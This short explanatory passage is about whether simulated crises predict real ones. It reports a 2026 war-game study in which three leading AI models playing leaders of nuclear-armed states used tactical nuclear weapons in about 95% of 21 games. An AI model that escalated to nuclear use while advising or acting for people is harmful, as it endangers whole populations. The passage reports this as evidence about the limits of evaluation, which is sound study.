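Simulated crises are easier to collect than real ones, but nobody knows how well they predict real ones. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 war games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. Nothing real was at stake, so the models might behave differently as advisers to a real government. The record of real nuclear crises is too short to check this.
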